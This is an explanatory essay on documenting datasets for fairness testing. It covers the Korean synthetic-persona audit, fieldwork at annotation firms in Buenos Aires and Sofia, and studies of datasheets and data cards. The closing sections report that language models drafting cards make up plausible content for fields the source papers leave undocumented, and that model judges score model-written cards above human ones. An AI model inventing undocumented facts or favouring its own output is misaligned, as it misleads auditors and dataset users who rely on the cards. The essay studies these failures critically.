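The relation between sex and occupation is weaker in the synthetic personas than in the official data under every version of the sorting, and women are 29% of machine operators in both main versions. The direction of the error is therefore much more certain than the verdict, and "weaker than in the official data" is a safer description than "failed".

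A high ratio can also be misleading, because V measures the strength of a relation and not its shape. The labor-force row passes with a ratio of 1.09, yet 61% of male personas aged 19 to 29 are in the labor force, compared with 45% of real men that age. Among men aged 60 and over, the rate is too low, at 44% for personas and 58% for real men.

The measured error also depends on which official table is used for comparison. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) examines the combination of sex, age group and province, for which the card documents no independence assumption. The share of any such group differs by at most 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 population register and by at most 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

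The share of personas aged 70 and over is 1.13 percentage points lower than in the April 2026 register but only 0.03 points lower than in the January 2025 register, so most of the apparent error comes from the aging of the real population. NVIDIA names the national statistics service as a source on the card, but not the tables, their dates or whom they cover. Song and Hong could find the closest match among the statistics they tried but couldn't tell which ones NVIDIA had used.

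### What NVIDIA's sentence disclosed

Bae reads the card as documenting sex and occupation as independent. But NVIDIA's sentence can be read more narrowly, and perhaps more naturally, to mean that sex and education each affect occupation and neither changes the effect of the other. A model built this way could reproduce women's share of every occupation exactly. It would go wrong only in tables that break occupation down by sex and education together, for instance if an engineering degree led men into factory jobs more often than women.

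On this reading, Bae found a different and more basic error than the one NVIDIA disclosed. The data don't fit the stronger reading either, since occupation does depend on sex in the personas, though too weakly. Women's share ranges from 25% of craft workers to 59% of service workers. Bae can't determine the cause, which could be a deliberate choice by NVIDIA, a tendency of the language model or a default setting in the software. Publishing the structure of the statistical model behind the occupations would help identify it.

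Other cards in the same family are more precise. NVIDIA states on the card for the American personas that occupation is independent of zip code given education, age and sex, and on the card for an extended version of the Japanese personas that occupation is independent of education given prefecture and sex. A reader can tell from either statement exactly which table to check.

Even a precise statement covers only the errors its writer knows about. A reader who checked only the disclosed assumption would have missed an error in the American personas. The wording for these personas implies that occupation does depend on sex, but in a quick comparison with US census data, Bae found that women are about half of the construction laborers among them and about 4% of real ones.

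The Korean sentence was still useful, despite its ambiguity. The dataset has 12 demographic columns, and so 66 pairs to check, and the sentence gave an outsider a reason to start with occupation. Bae's results appeared within months of the release, whereas the false sex codes in German Credit went uncorrected for 25 years. The audit was also cheap, with about $14 spent on outside AI services. But the sentence didn't indicate how large the error was, since the same wording could describe personas that kept 95% of the relation between sex and occupation or only 10%.

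### Consequences for a fairness test

The effect on a fairness test depends on what the test is for. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of machine operators and 50% of everyone else, without using sex as an input. With the official counts in the invented table, it approves 59% of men and 51.5% of women, a demographic parity difference of 7.5 percentage points. With the synthetic counts, it approves 56% of both. A tester who used the synthetic people would report no gap, even though the model would approve real women less often than real men.

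If the synthetic data kept half of the relation, the test would find half of the gap. The ratio for the Korean personas can't be used in the same way to scale a measured gap back up, because with nine occupational groups the distortion depends on which jobs the model favors. The result could be badly wrong for a model that favors managers and nearly correct for one that favors professionals. A tester would need the errors for each occupation, which neither the card nor a single V provides.

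This kind of test is common. *PopResume* (2026), for example, looks for gender gaps in the scores that AI models give résumés, using a dataset meant to represent the population. In one part of the test, the résumés don't state the applicant's gender, so any gap must come from differences in what men's and women's résumés contain. A dataset that flattened those differences would hide the gap.

Flattened data can help with another kind of test. A tester needs plenty of both women and men who operate machines to find out whether a model gives a woman a lower score than a man with the same record. The official counts in the example include only 20 such women, and the synthetic counts include 80. The real proportion is lower, but that doesn't matter here because the tester compares people within one occupation.

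Bae recommends the Korean personas for trying out software and prompts, but not for estimating how many women work in an occupation. Greco and colleagues similarly warn that controlled sampling doesn't guarantee that data will match a real population, and advise users who need a match to check the data against outside statistics.

### PersonaHub

Bae also tried the method on PersonaHub, a persona collection from another source. Its card doesn't list which attributes its creators treated as independent, and the personas are free text without demographic columns. Bae therefore had to choose a relation to test, and searched the first million personas for words that revealed both sex and one of four occupations. Only 1,591 of them (0.16%) were usable.

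In these records, V for sex and occupation was 0.208, compared with 0.594 in American census data, a ratio of 0.35. Women were underrepresented among teachers and overrepresented among software developers. This ratio is much weaker evidence than the one for the Korean personas, even though it looks worse, because personas whose text happens to reveal their sex may differ from the rest and because Bae chose to compare them with the United States. Bae presents the exercise as a demonstration that the calculation works elsewhere, since there was no stated assumption to test.

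Bae proposes that dataset cards list each independence assumption in a machine-readable form. Each entry would record the attributes involved, the kind of assumption, the source of the marginal distribution, and whether anyone had checked the joint distribution. Such an entry would have removed the ambiguity in NVIDIA's sentence. NVIDIA could also publish the joint tables, which would raise few privacy concerns because the people are invented.

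### Accuracy and fairness

Bae describes a departure from the official relation between sex and occupation as "a fidelity signal, not a fairness verdict". The finished data would look the same whether NVIDIA failed to reproduce the Korean labor market or deliberately included more women managers than Korea has.

Other researchers interpret the same statistic the opposite way. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of personas invented by language models, treats a higher V between gender and occupation as more severe bias, because it means the models assign jobs by stereotype. By that standard, the weak relation in the Korean personas is an improvement. Both interpretations are reasonable, since someone simulating the labor market needs the real proportions, while someone generating characters for a children's book may not want them.

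The official tables aren't neutral either. Bae points out that they are the state's classifications, and that the audit measures agreement with them, not whether they are valid. The state chose to define nine major occupational groups and to class building guards as unskilled manual workers, and the second decision helped move the ratio across the threshold. A dataset could score a perfect 1.0 by reproducing every such decision. Whether it should do so depends on its purpose, which NVIDIA could partly clarify by stating on the card whether it intended the extra women managers.

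## Annotation companies: who decides the categories

Companies that build computer vision models, which interpret images, often pay an annotation company to label their training data. The client usually sends a list of labels with the pictures, so the categories in a commercial image dataset may come from an email. The occupational groups Bae used to check the Korean personas, by contrast, come from a published national classification.

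Some critics think a datasheet misses what matters most about this arrangement. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) call the question about subpopulations helpful, but say that naming a dataset's racial categories doesn't reveal the assumptions behind them. They also think the questions about who created the data and what the workers earned do too little to show who had authority over whom. A client could answer all 57 questions truthfully without disclosing that it alone decided the categories.

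### Two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia

This criticism is based on several weeks of fieldwork in mid-2019 at two annotation companies that hire people from poor or vulnerable groups. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighborhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. It paid the freelancers per picture or per label.

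*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews there and elsewhere, including some with managers of larger annotation companies and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labeled images. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* uses 30 interviews, and *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses 33, plus five workshops. The interview counts can't be added together because all three papers include the 2019 fieldwork. The papers are closer to one long study of two companies than to three separate studies.

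The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected to trace decisions more easily there, so the findings may not hold for looser arrangements. In Sofia, most annotators had limited English and sometimes gave very simple answers. An annotator who said little about racial categories may have had doubts but lacked the English to express them.

### Seven ethnicities

One project in Sofia involved the kind of pictures people keep on their phones, such as selfies and family groups. A local computer vision company wanted them for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. Its email told the annotators to draw a box around each face and choose from these labels:

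- Sex: male or female
- Age: baby (up to 2), boy or girl (2 to 16), man or woman (16 to 65), old man or old woman (65 and over)
- Ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican

Three of the seven ethnicities are East Asian nationalities, while a Nigerian would presumably have to be labeled "Afroamerican". There is no label for people from the Middle East, although about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from there. The email didn't offer "other" or "unclear", so most annotators would have had to label people from their own region Caucasian or something even less suitable.

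The annotators told the researchers that the work was easy. Ali, the project manager (names are pseudonyms), said nobody had asked him a question about it. To show how he could tell that someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes. Eva, the company's founder, said that when annotators were unsure, they asked the client and usually did what the client said. So annotators could ask how to apply a label, but nobody described a way for them to add one.

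Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification so that people take it for the natural order. The explanation fits but is hard to test, because annotators would call the labels obvious whether they had accepted an imposed classification or simply agreed with it. The fieldwork does show that the client chose the categories and that annotators at both companies mostly took their doubts to a superior instead of settling them among themselves. This narrower finding is enough for the argument about datasheets.

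### When workers chose the categories

A project in Buenos Aires was an exception because the client left the categories to the annotators. The client, a large local company that had given the same trial job to several competing annotation companies, wanted the vehicles entering a gas station counted and classified from video. The annotators started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they watched. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category.

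The annotators were uneasy about being free to choose the categories. Nati, who checked quality, said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. The client therefore influenced the categories without stating a preference. A datasheet that credited the categories to the annotators would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about the client's influence.

Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled being sure of her labels on an earlier project until the client rejected them, at which point she concluded that she had been wrong all along. Deferring to the client is reasonable for vehicles, since the client knows which distinctions its product needs. It is much less reasonable for ethnicity, because a client looking at a stranger's photograph knows no more about that person's ethnicity than the annotator does, and less than the person photographed.

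To save time, Nati's team had each annotator count only one type of vehicle. This made the results harder to check, and Nati said the client wouldn't pay for anyone to cross-check them. If only one person labels each item, there is no disagreement to report, even on a very detailed form.

Other kinds of annotation work have different hierarchies. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three online platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. On online platforms like these, software manages much of the work, so an annotator who is unsure may have no supervisor to ask.

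### Asking who decided

Miceli and colleagues propose adding questions about people to a dataset's documentation. The table applies four of them to the face project.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whose product do the labels serve? | A computer vision company's facial recognition model for phones |
| Whose reasoning is behind the categories? | The client's, but its reasons are unknown |
| Who settled doubts about a label? | The client, if anyone asked |
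| Who decided whether labels were correct? | The founder was responsible for quality, and Ali checked the boxes around the faces |

Someone planning a fairness test would learn from these answers that the ethnicity labels follow one company's instructions. High agreement between annotators would then be weak evidence that the labels are right. The answers don't give the client's reasons for choosing seven ethnicities, so a form would have to ask for those too.

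Existing forms of documentation rarely record who decided the categories or why. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* compares six documentation proposals or applications of such proposals. Only one covers the reasons for the categories, only one the procedure for settling discrepancies, and only one the hierarchy in which people worked.

Miceli and colleagues also want clients to keep the instructions they sent and a record of how they resolved ambiguities. Publishing the instructions might be the most useful step, and the easiest, because they already exist. Anyone who read the email about faces could see that it had no label for a Syrian.

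The 2021 workshops shifted attention to what the annotators needed. According to *Documenting Data Production Processes*, participants wanted documentation to tell workers about the task, the team and the pay, and to pass workers' comments back to the client. The researchers provided interpreters and tried to keep managers from dominating the discussion, which matters when people are describing their employer's practices.

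This would make documentation useful while the data is still being produced. Ali didn't know why a Spanish client wanted outlines drawn around the damage on thousands of cars, and annotators in Sofia often lacked such information. Someone who knew that a face model was meant for customers in Dubai could warn the client that its list of categories left out most of them.

### What the companies said about cost

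Eva thought clients would probably not want to spend time or money on bias in the labels. Anna, an intern studying the company's social impact, suspected that clients would rather hire a company that "doesn't ask too many questions". Four managers at other annotation companies also described clients as uninterested in these issues. According to Miceli and colleagues, one of the main obstacles to documentation is that it is seen as a burden.

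Much of this evidence comes from suppliers describing their customers. The Berlin company interviewed for the 2020 paper wasn't a client of either annotation company, and the paper doesn't include an interview with the client who wrote the list of ethnicities. That client might have had a reason for the list, or might have copied it from an older project.

The remarks also group together tasks that require very different resources. Having a second person label every face would roughly double the labeling bill, while writing down who chose the categories would take a few minutes. The client's refusal to pay for cross-checks therefore isn't evidence that it would refuse to document who chose the categories.

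Secrecy may be the harder problem. The Spanish client asked the researchers not to publish its labels, which it considered a strategic advantage. A company that won't reveal its categories can't explain them in public, but it could explain them to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement.

Miceli and colleagues argue that companies would benefit from better records, which can help settle disputes with clients, show compliance with the law and preserve knowledge when workers leave. A private record would be enough for these purposes. The people in the photographs, who have the most to lose from a bad category, aren't customers of either company, so companies will probably publish their records only under outside pressure.

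### Values in what creators leave out

Fieldwork takes months, but published documentation is available for hundreds of datasets. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* uses that documentation to study what the creators of computer vision datasets value. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton collected about 500 datasets and selected 113, described in 114 publications. They coded each text for the same 95 variables and also read the texts more freely for recurring themes.

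They concluded that creators favor four values at the expense of four others.

| Favored | Neglected | What the contrast means |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Collecting data quickly and cheaply, or taking time over the people involved |
| Universality | Contextuality | Trying to represent the world in general, or a particular place and purpose |
| Impartiality | Positionality | Presenting labels as neutral, or explaining who made them and from what standpoint |
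| Model work | Data work | Effort spent on algorithms, or on making the data |

The client's email fits this pattern. It was quick to write, and in it the client treated seven labels as enough for any face and ethnicity as something an annotator could see.

Some of the evidence is what creators wrote, since someone who praises a dataset for its size or low cost has stated a priority. But few people would write that they don't care about their annotators, so the claims about neglected values depend heavily on what the documentation omits, such as who the annotators were.

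### Does silence show a value?

A creator might leave something out only because a conference paper has a page limit. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, suggest that important decisions go unexplained perhaps because researchers have to fit the dataset into a paper about methods. They add that papers solely about datasets rarely get into the leading conferences. Two of the co-authors, Hanna and Denton, are also among the three people who interpret omissions as a sign of values, so they have offered both explanations.

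Page limits can't fully explain why papers leave out details about their data. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* also covers websites and slides, where space is less limited, and publications varied widely in how much space they gave to data. Limits also force people to choose what to include. If a paper has room for three pages of model comparisons but not for one sentence on racial categories, someone thought the comparisons mattered more.

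That person may have been a reviewer, though, so a pattern across 113 datasets is good evidence of what the field rewards but much weaker evidence of what any one creator believes. Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton accept that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. Creators may also stay silent because a category seems too obvious to explain, because they promised confidentiality, or because they don't know. Eva didn't know where the face pictures came from, or whether the people in them knew about the project.

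How much a reader can learn from a team's silence depends on whether the team was asked a direct question. Suppose 50 of 100 teams thought carefully about their racial categories and 50 didn't. The invented numbers below compare a paper, where nobody asks about the categories, with a form that includes a question about them.

| | Nobody asks | A form asks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful teams that give no reason | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
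| Careless teams that give no reason | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Share of silent teams that were careless | 48 of 78 (62%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Share of stated reasons that come from careless teams | 2 of 22 (9%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |

Most of the careful teams give no reason unless they are asked for one, so silence alone means little. If a form includes the question, a blank answer is a strong sign that the team had no reason. But 20 careless teams will also answer the question, most likely with a reason they thought of afterwards, so readers can trust the stated reasons less. A datasheet with an added question about categories would have the same problem.

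Published documents can't show which reasons came after the decisions were made. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose historical research into how and why people created well-known datasets, and whose values influenced their choices. Such research could recover some of the original reasons, if the people involved still remember them.

### Records made before the data

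Gebru and colleagues have a good reply to the criticism about authority, since they meant the questions to prompt reflection early. In the face project, the form would then have gone to the client, who had the most power over the categories and could have added a label with one line of text. But the completed datasheet wouldn't show later readers whether the client had thought about the questions in advance or filled in the form on the day of release.

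Hutchinson and colleagues propose making this visible by writing a separate document at each stage of a project, as software engineering teams do, and giving every document a named owner. The last column below gives examples of what each document might have recorded about the faces.

| Document | What it covers | In the face project |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | What the data is for and what it must contain | Why a phone product needs ethnicity at all |
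| Design document | How to meet the requirements, and which alternatives the team considered | Why there are seven labels, and who rejected a longer list |
| Implementation diary | What happened during the work, and why | What annotators did with faces that fit no label |
| Testing report | Whether the data meets the requirements and could cause harm | How often labels match what the people pictured say |
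| Maintenance plan | How someone will find and correct errors | How a person could get a wrong label changed |

The requirements template includes a list of approvers and a log of changes, so a reader could see who accepted the categories and when. If the people consulted want different things, the team should record the conflict and how it ended. Annotators can write in the implementation diary, and a team could use issue-tracking software to block a decision until someone justifies it.

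This answers much of what Miceli and colleagues ask for and is the strongest reply to their criticism. It would also make invented reasons easier to detect, because an explanation dated after the labeling would stand out. But a client that wouldn't pay for cross-checks may not pay for five documents. Hutchinson and colleagues, who all worked at Google, acknowledge that the costs and benefits need more testing. They also describe sharing information as only the first step toward accountability, which they say requires someone who can question the owners and impose consequences.

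Recording who holds authority doesn't transfer it to anyone else. With all five documents in place, the client could still reject an annotator's suggestion, but it would have to attribute the decision to a named person.

### Disagreement between annotators

Clients and annotation companies usually treat disagreement between annotators as an error to remove. Eva described her company's meetings on inconsistent labels as a way to standardize "everyone's understanding". Standardizing makes sense when labeling scratches on a car door, but with ethnicity it can hide how uncertain the labels are.

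Suppose five annotators look at 100 faces, and on each face three choose "Latino" and two choose "Caucasian". Of the ten possible pairs of annotators, four agree (three among those who chose "Latino" and one among those who chose "Caucasian"), so agreement is 40%. The client then instructs the annotators to label faces like these "Latino". They all comply, and agreement rises to 100%, although nobody has learned anything about the people in the pictures. A datasheet that reported only the final agreement would make the labels look excellent.

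A dataset can avoid this by keeping each annotator's first answer next to the final label, and the date of any new rule. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly suggest storing the origin of a label in the dataset itself. An analyst could then repeat a fairness test without the contested faces, or count each of those faces as three-fifths Latino and two-fifths Caucasian, and see whether the result changes.

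It also matters who disagrees. CrowdWorkSheets, a framework that Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, asks dataset creators to document how they formulated the task, selected annotators, chose a platform, and analyzed, released and maintained the labels. It is based partly on the idea that annotators' experience affects how they label. If the two people who chose "Caucasian" were the only Latin Americans among the five, outvoting them would discard the best-informed answers. Recording who disagreed in this way requires asking annotators about their backgrounds, which could put refugees at risk if the answers leaked.

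### Giving annotators a say

Some recent projects have given annotators more influence over the work. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) organized workshops in several languages where journalists and activists labeled news stories about gender-related violence. The organizers valued the participants' knowledge of the subject and encouraged them to discuss the labels. These participants cared about the topic, but an annotator paid by the picture loses money by stopping to talk, so a commercial version would have to pay for the discussion.

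The creators of World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food from many cultures, kept notes while they worked. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes a shared document in which the organizers discussed feedback from the community. Four months after the collection ended, nine of the organizers wrote down their reflections. The notes made at the time are better evidence of why they made decisions, while the reflections may include problems nobody noticed until later. All nine had collected data as well as organized the project, so the people writing the record were also the ones with authority, a very different position from that of the Sofia annotators.

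In Africa, workers have started documenting the industry themselves. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports on a seven-month project between a workers' union and the organization PersonalData.IO. Members pooled what they knew to map data companies, and the union sent a questionnaire through its own network. Such a record doesn't depend on clients being willing to fill in a form. But it can't easily include the categories a client chose, because workers who published the instructions might break a confidentiality agreement.

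## What people write when asked to fill in a datasheet

No one can know whether a datasheet would have changed the mind of the client who listed seven ethnicities. But researchers have tested whether engineers notice more problems in a dataset when they have a datasheet, and studied what happens when practitioners try to write one.

### An experiment with readers

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately flawed dataset. In the scenario, a chain of jewelry stores wanted to use its security cameras to detect faces, and later to recognize repeat offenders and spot suspicious behavior. The engineers received 171 photographs, supposedly a random sample from a larger dataset, and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them. About 71% of the photographs showed men, and 89% showed people who looked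 white.

Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. In it, Boyd disclosed that the website the photographs came from had mostly white and male users, and that the people pictured might not have consented. The engineers thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, and didn't ask directly about ethical issues until the end.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
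|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The one engineer who never raised an issue had a datasheet but didn't read it.

This is encouraging, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 engineers would have spoken up anyway, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The difference was smaller for biased training data alone, which five of 11 engineers with a datasheet and four of 12 without one mentioned while working. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been thinking about race and policing.

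Almost all the engineers could name an issue when asked, so they evidently knew such problems exist. Boyd suggests that a datasheet may work by signaling that these problems are part of the job. One engineer read the answer about subpopulations and said they didn't care. A little later, they read that nobody had analyzed how the dataset might affect the people in it, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

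A plain description of who is in the data can help even someone already thinking about bias. One engineer without a datasheet brought up bias in face recognition within 90 seconds, then opened the photographs and thought they were "almost uniformly distributed".

### Disagreement about what balanced data means

Engineers who noticed the imbalance still had to decide what a balanced dataset would look like. In the interviews, they gave different answers, and some gave more than one.

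| What the mix of people should match | Engineers |
|---|---|
| The stores' customers or locations | 4 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 4 |
| The US population | 2 |
| Whatever makes the model similarly accurate for each group | 2 |
| The criminal population | 1 |

These goals lead to very different datasets. With four racial groups, a quarter of the people would be Black if the groups were equal in size, and about one in eight if the dataset matched the US population. Matching the criminal population would require records of who commits crimes, which have the same problem as the re-arrest column in COMPAS.

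The engineers also disagreed about methods. Eight would collect more data, and two considered digitally darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one doubted the idea because facial features differ too. One suggested deleting images on which the model performed badly, which would raise its measured accuracy without helping anyone who looked like the people in those images.

Four engineers considered replacing the dataset entirely, and all four had a datasheet. Boyd thinks the extra detail may have given them the confidence to reject the dataset. That would be useful, although the numbers are very small. The engineers couldn't learn from the datasheet which kind of balance to aim for, because that depends on where the model will be used and what it will do.

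The experiment also tested an unusually candid datasheet. The researcher who wrote it had introduced the flaws and wanted to know whether readers would find them. A company describing its own product has less reason to be so open.

### What practitioners made of the questions

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 employees who create datasets at one large international technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers. Each participant described how they usually documented data, tried to answer every datasheet question for a dataset they had recently worked with, and then gave a second interview.

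The participants thought documentation was useful for tasks such as finding datasets and learning about unfamiliar ones. But they didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, the industry's term for developing AI with attention to matters such as fairness, safety and privacy, even though one question asks how the dataset identifies demographic groups. They paid more attention to whether the company had approved a dataset for a particular use than to whether anyone should use it that way and what might go wrong.

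They were also unsure how much detail to give, and when they didn't know an answer, they typically didn't ask anyone. Both problems could leave a sensitive attribute poorly documented. Someone who works with a table of customers may know that it has a gender column but not whether customers filled it in or a program guessed it from their first names. A message to the team that built the table might settle the question in minutes.

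Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They put all the questions in one Word document, left out the guidance on when to answer each one, and had participants describe data they had already worked with. Creators who saw the questions before collecting data might think harder about them. Still, many companies would probably fill in the form after the work is done, as participants did here. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write the original questions, so they had little reason to want a discouraging result.

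They recommend more explicit prompts for reflection and practical guidance on how features of a dataset could cause harm. For a race column, a prompt might ask who would have trouble finding themselves in the list of categories. People are more likely to think about fairness when answering that question than when reporting the size of each group.

### Counting the blanks

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the documentation of 100 popular public datasets against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. They took 25 each from Hugging Face (a site for sharing datasets and models), Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository, and looked only at each dataset's download page. The work first appeared at a conference in 2023, so the sites may have changed since.

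| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| What each record represents | 92% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| Uses the creators advise against | 2% |
| Erratum | 0% |
| **Datasets about people only (38)** | |
| Whether individuals or subpopulations can be identified | 15% |
| Whether people consented | 5% |
| Whether the data is sensitive | 3% |

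The 3% is one dataset and the 15% is about six. The 15% may overstate how many pages describe demographic groups, because the checklist combines subpopulations with whether someone could identify an individual. Some of the 100 datasets may not have needed an erratum, but German Credit is unlikely to be the only popular dataset with mistakes in its documentation.

A site's design affects what creators write. On Hugging Face, 44% of the pages had some information about the people who processed or labeled the data, apparently because the site's dataset cards include tags for it. No page on the other three sites had any. A tag such as "crowdsourced" helps, but it leaves out the instructions the workers received.

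Mahima Pushkarna and two colleagues proposed another format, Data Cards, in 2022, and it has influenced later work on dataset cards. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 12 sections. The bias and fairness section covers demographic representation and known biases, but its description doesn't mention the reasons for the categories.

Researchers used a language model to sort the text of 6,481 Hugging Face dataset cards into sections and estimate how complete each card was. The cards had far more about technical matters such as structure and collection than about privacy, ethics or limitations. Cards tended to be less complete for datasets that crowdworkers had labeled (a correlation of −0.38), even though readers need more explanation of such labels.

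These audits measure completeness, not correctness. Rondina and colleagues describe completeness as the first thing to check, since nobody can verify a missing answer. Checking correctness takes much more work. An auditor can quickly see that a page gives each patient's race, but finding out whether the entries are right may require a survey of hundreds of families, as it did in Kansas City.

### Croissant and the papers behind the data

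Croissant is a standard format for machine-readable descriptions of datasets. More than 700,000 datasets have one, but websites can generate a basic description from the data files alone. Such a description may list a column called "race" and its data type, but not who filled in that column. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made the format's responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions.

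That information is more likely to be in the paper that introduced the dataset. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) examined 602 such papers, mostly for heavily downloaded datasets, and recorded which of Croissant's 30 fields each one documented. Human annotators checked the results for 102 papers, while the results for the other 500 came from a language model alone. The papers documented 19.2 fields on average.

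| Field | Papers checked by people | Papers read only by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| How annotators labeled the data | 93% | 85% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Sensitive attributes | 30% | 26% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |

Some of the papers cover code and robotics, where there may be no people to describe, so the 30% for sensitive attributes isn't a failure rate. The low figure for missing data is more worrying for fairness tests, because dropping incomplete records greatly distorted the death rates in the hospital example.

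Almost every paper mentions limitations, but a sentence saying that the dataset is mostly in English would count. None of the 30 fields is specifically for the reasons behind a dataset's categories. A creator could give those reasons under the labeling method or known biases, but could also fill in both fields without doing so.

Arda and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis of Hugging Face dataset cards by Xinyu Yang and colleagues. According to their summary, creators complete the responsible-AI sections less than 2% of the time. The two sets of datasets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if both are roughly right, many creators describe limitations in a paper and never copy them to the page where people download the data. This is the sparsity that Fabris and colleagues described, and it should be much easier to fix than a lack of knowledge about the data.

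### Drafts by language models

A language model could do the copying. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation because they wanted creators to reflect as they wrote, but a datasheet drafted by a model may be better than an empty one. Hugging Face has over 500,000 public datasets, and in 2025 people added more than 32,000 a month. The practitioners who tried the datasheet questions also wanted as much automation as possible.

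Those practitioners showed little sign of reflecting as they wrote datasheets by hand, which weakens the case against automation. Readers can also benefit from simple facts. Engineers in Boyd's experiment noticed an ethical issue six times while reading the datasheet, and in three of those cases the passage was about something technical, such as how the photographs were selected. A model can extract facts like these from a paper.

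Arda and colleagues tested how well models do this. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1 and cost about 13 cents a paper. It scored 0.73 on annotator demographics but only 0.53 on sensitive attributes. The sensitive attributes score is rough, because it was graded by another model that agreed with human graders on only six of ten answers for that field. Newer models will probably be better at finding what a paper contains.

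Models had particular difficulty with fields that the paper didn't document, which they tended to fill in instead of leaving blank. When the paper did document the responsible-AI fields, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left only 2.4% of them empty.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 papers about datasets of people explain how race was recorded. A model finds the explanation in 291 of them and writes a plausible one for 140 of the other 700. Almost a third of the 431 explanations in the resulting cards then have no basis in the papers. An auditor who only counted answers would rate the cards as more complete than the papers.

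Arda and colleagues recommend the usual safeguard of having the creator check the draft, but their own results suggest that this is a limited safeguard because the draft influences the checked answers. Annotators produced the first set of answers by checking drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ten papers, the researchers repeated the process with drafts by GPT-5.4. Measured against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634.

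The papers were the same, so the checkers must have accepted much of whichever draft they received. Some of this is harmless because two different answers can both be acceptable. But the checkers had experience with machine learning data and were asked to find mistakes, and a dataset creator with a conference deadline may check less carefully.

### Borrowing answers from other datasets

Zhang and colleagues go further with a system that queries a dataset's paper and web page for up to ten rounds per field, then fills any remaining blanks by adapting text from the cards of similar datasets. It may borrow intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations, but not facts such as who made the dataset. Their example cards mark the borrowed text.

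Copying limitations from another dataset's documentation is risky when they concern particular groups. For example, the statement that nobody in the dataset lives in mainland China is true of FHIBE, but it could seem plausible on another face dataset's card and be false there.

The system's dataset cards did well or badly depending on who judged them. The table gives average scores out of 5.

| Judge | Cards written by people | Cards written by the system |
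|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.31 | 4.48 |
| First group of students | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Second group of students | 3.70 | 2.74 |

Both models rated the system's cards above those written by people, but both groups of data science students preferred the human-written cards. The claim that the system "surpasses human-authored data cards" is therefore true only when language models are the judges. One of those models, Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the system's cards. I give more weight to the students, particularly because the system scored lower with both groups on accuracy and on faithfulness to the sources.

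Other students, not the datasets' creators, wrote the human-written cards, using papers, web pages and machine-generated cards. The comparison is therefore between two ways of summarizing public information, and neither could recover a reason the creators never published.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

A model with the finished data can do some things better than most creators. It can count every group, and it might flag implausible totals like those in German Credit. It can also compare a list of racial categories with those in the US census and report that they match.

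A match doesn't show why the creators chose those categories, though. They may have thought the census categories suited their purpose, copied them from an older dataset without thinking, or followed a client's instructions. If an email or a comment in the code records the reason, a model with access to the emails and code can probably find it faster than a person. This is another reason for teams to keep records as they work, as Hutchinson and colleagues recommend.

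If no such record exists, the model can only suggest a reason that people often give for similar choices. For the seven ethnicities in Sofia, it might write that they represent the main markets for mobile phones. This is plausible, but the model would have no evidence for it, and a reader couldn't tell that it was a guess. A person can invent a reason too, but the person who made the choice may remember the real one.

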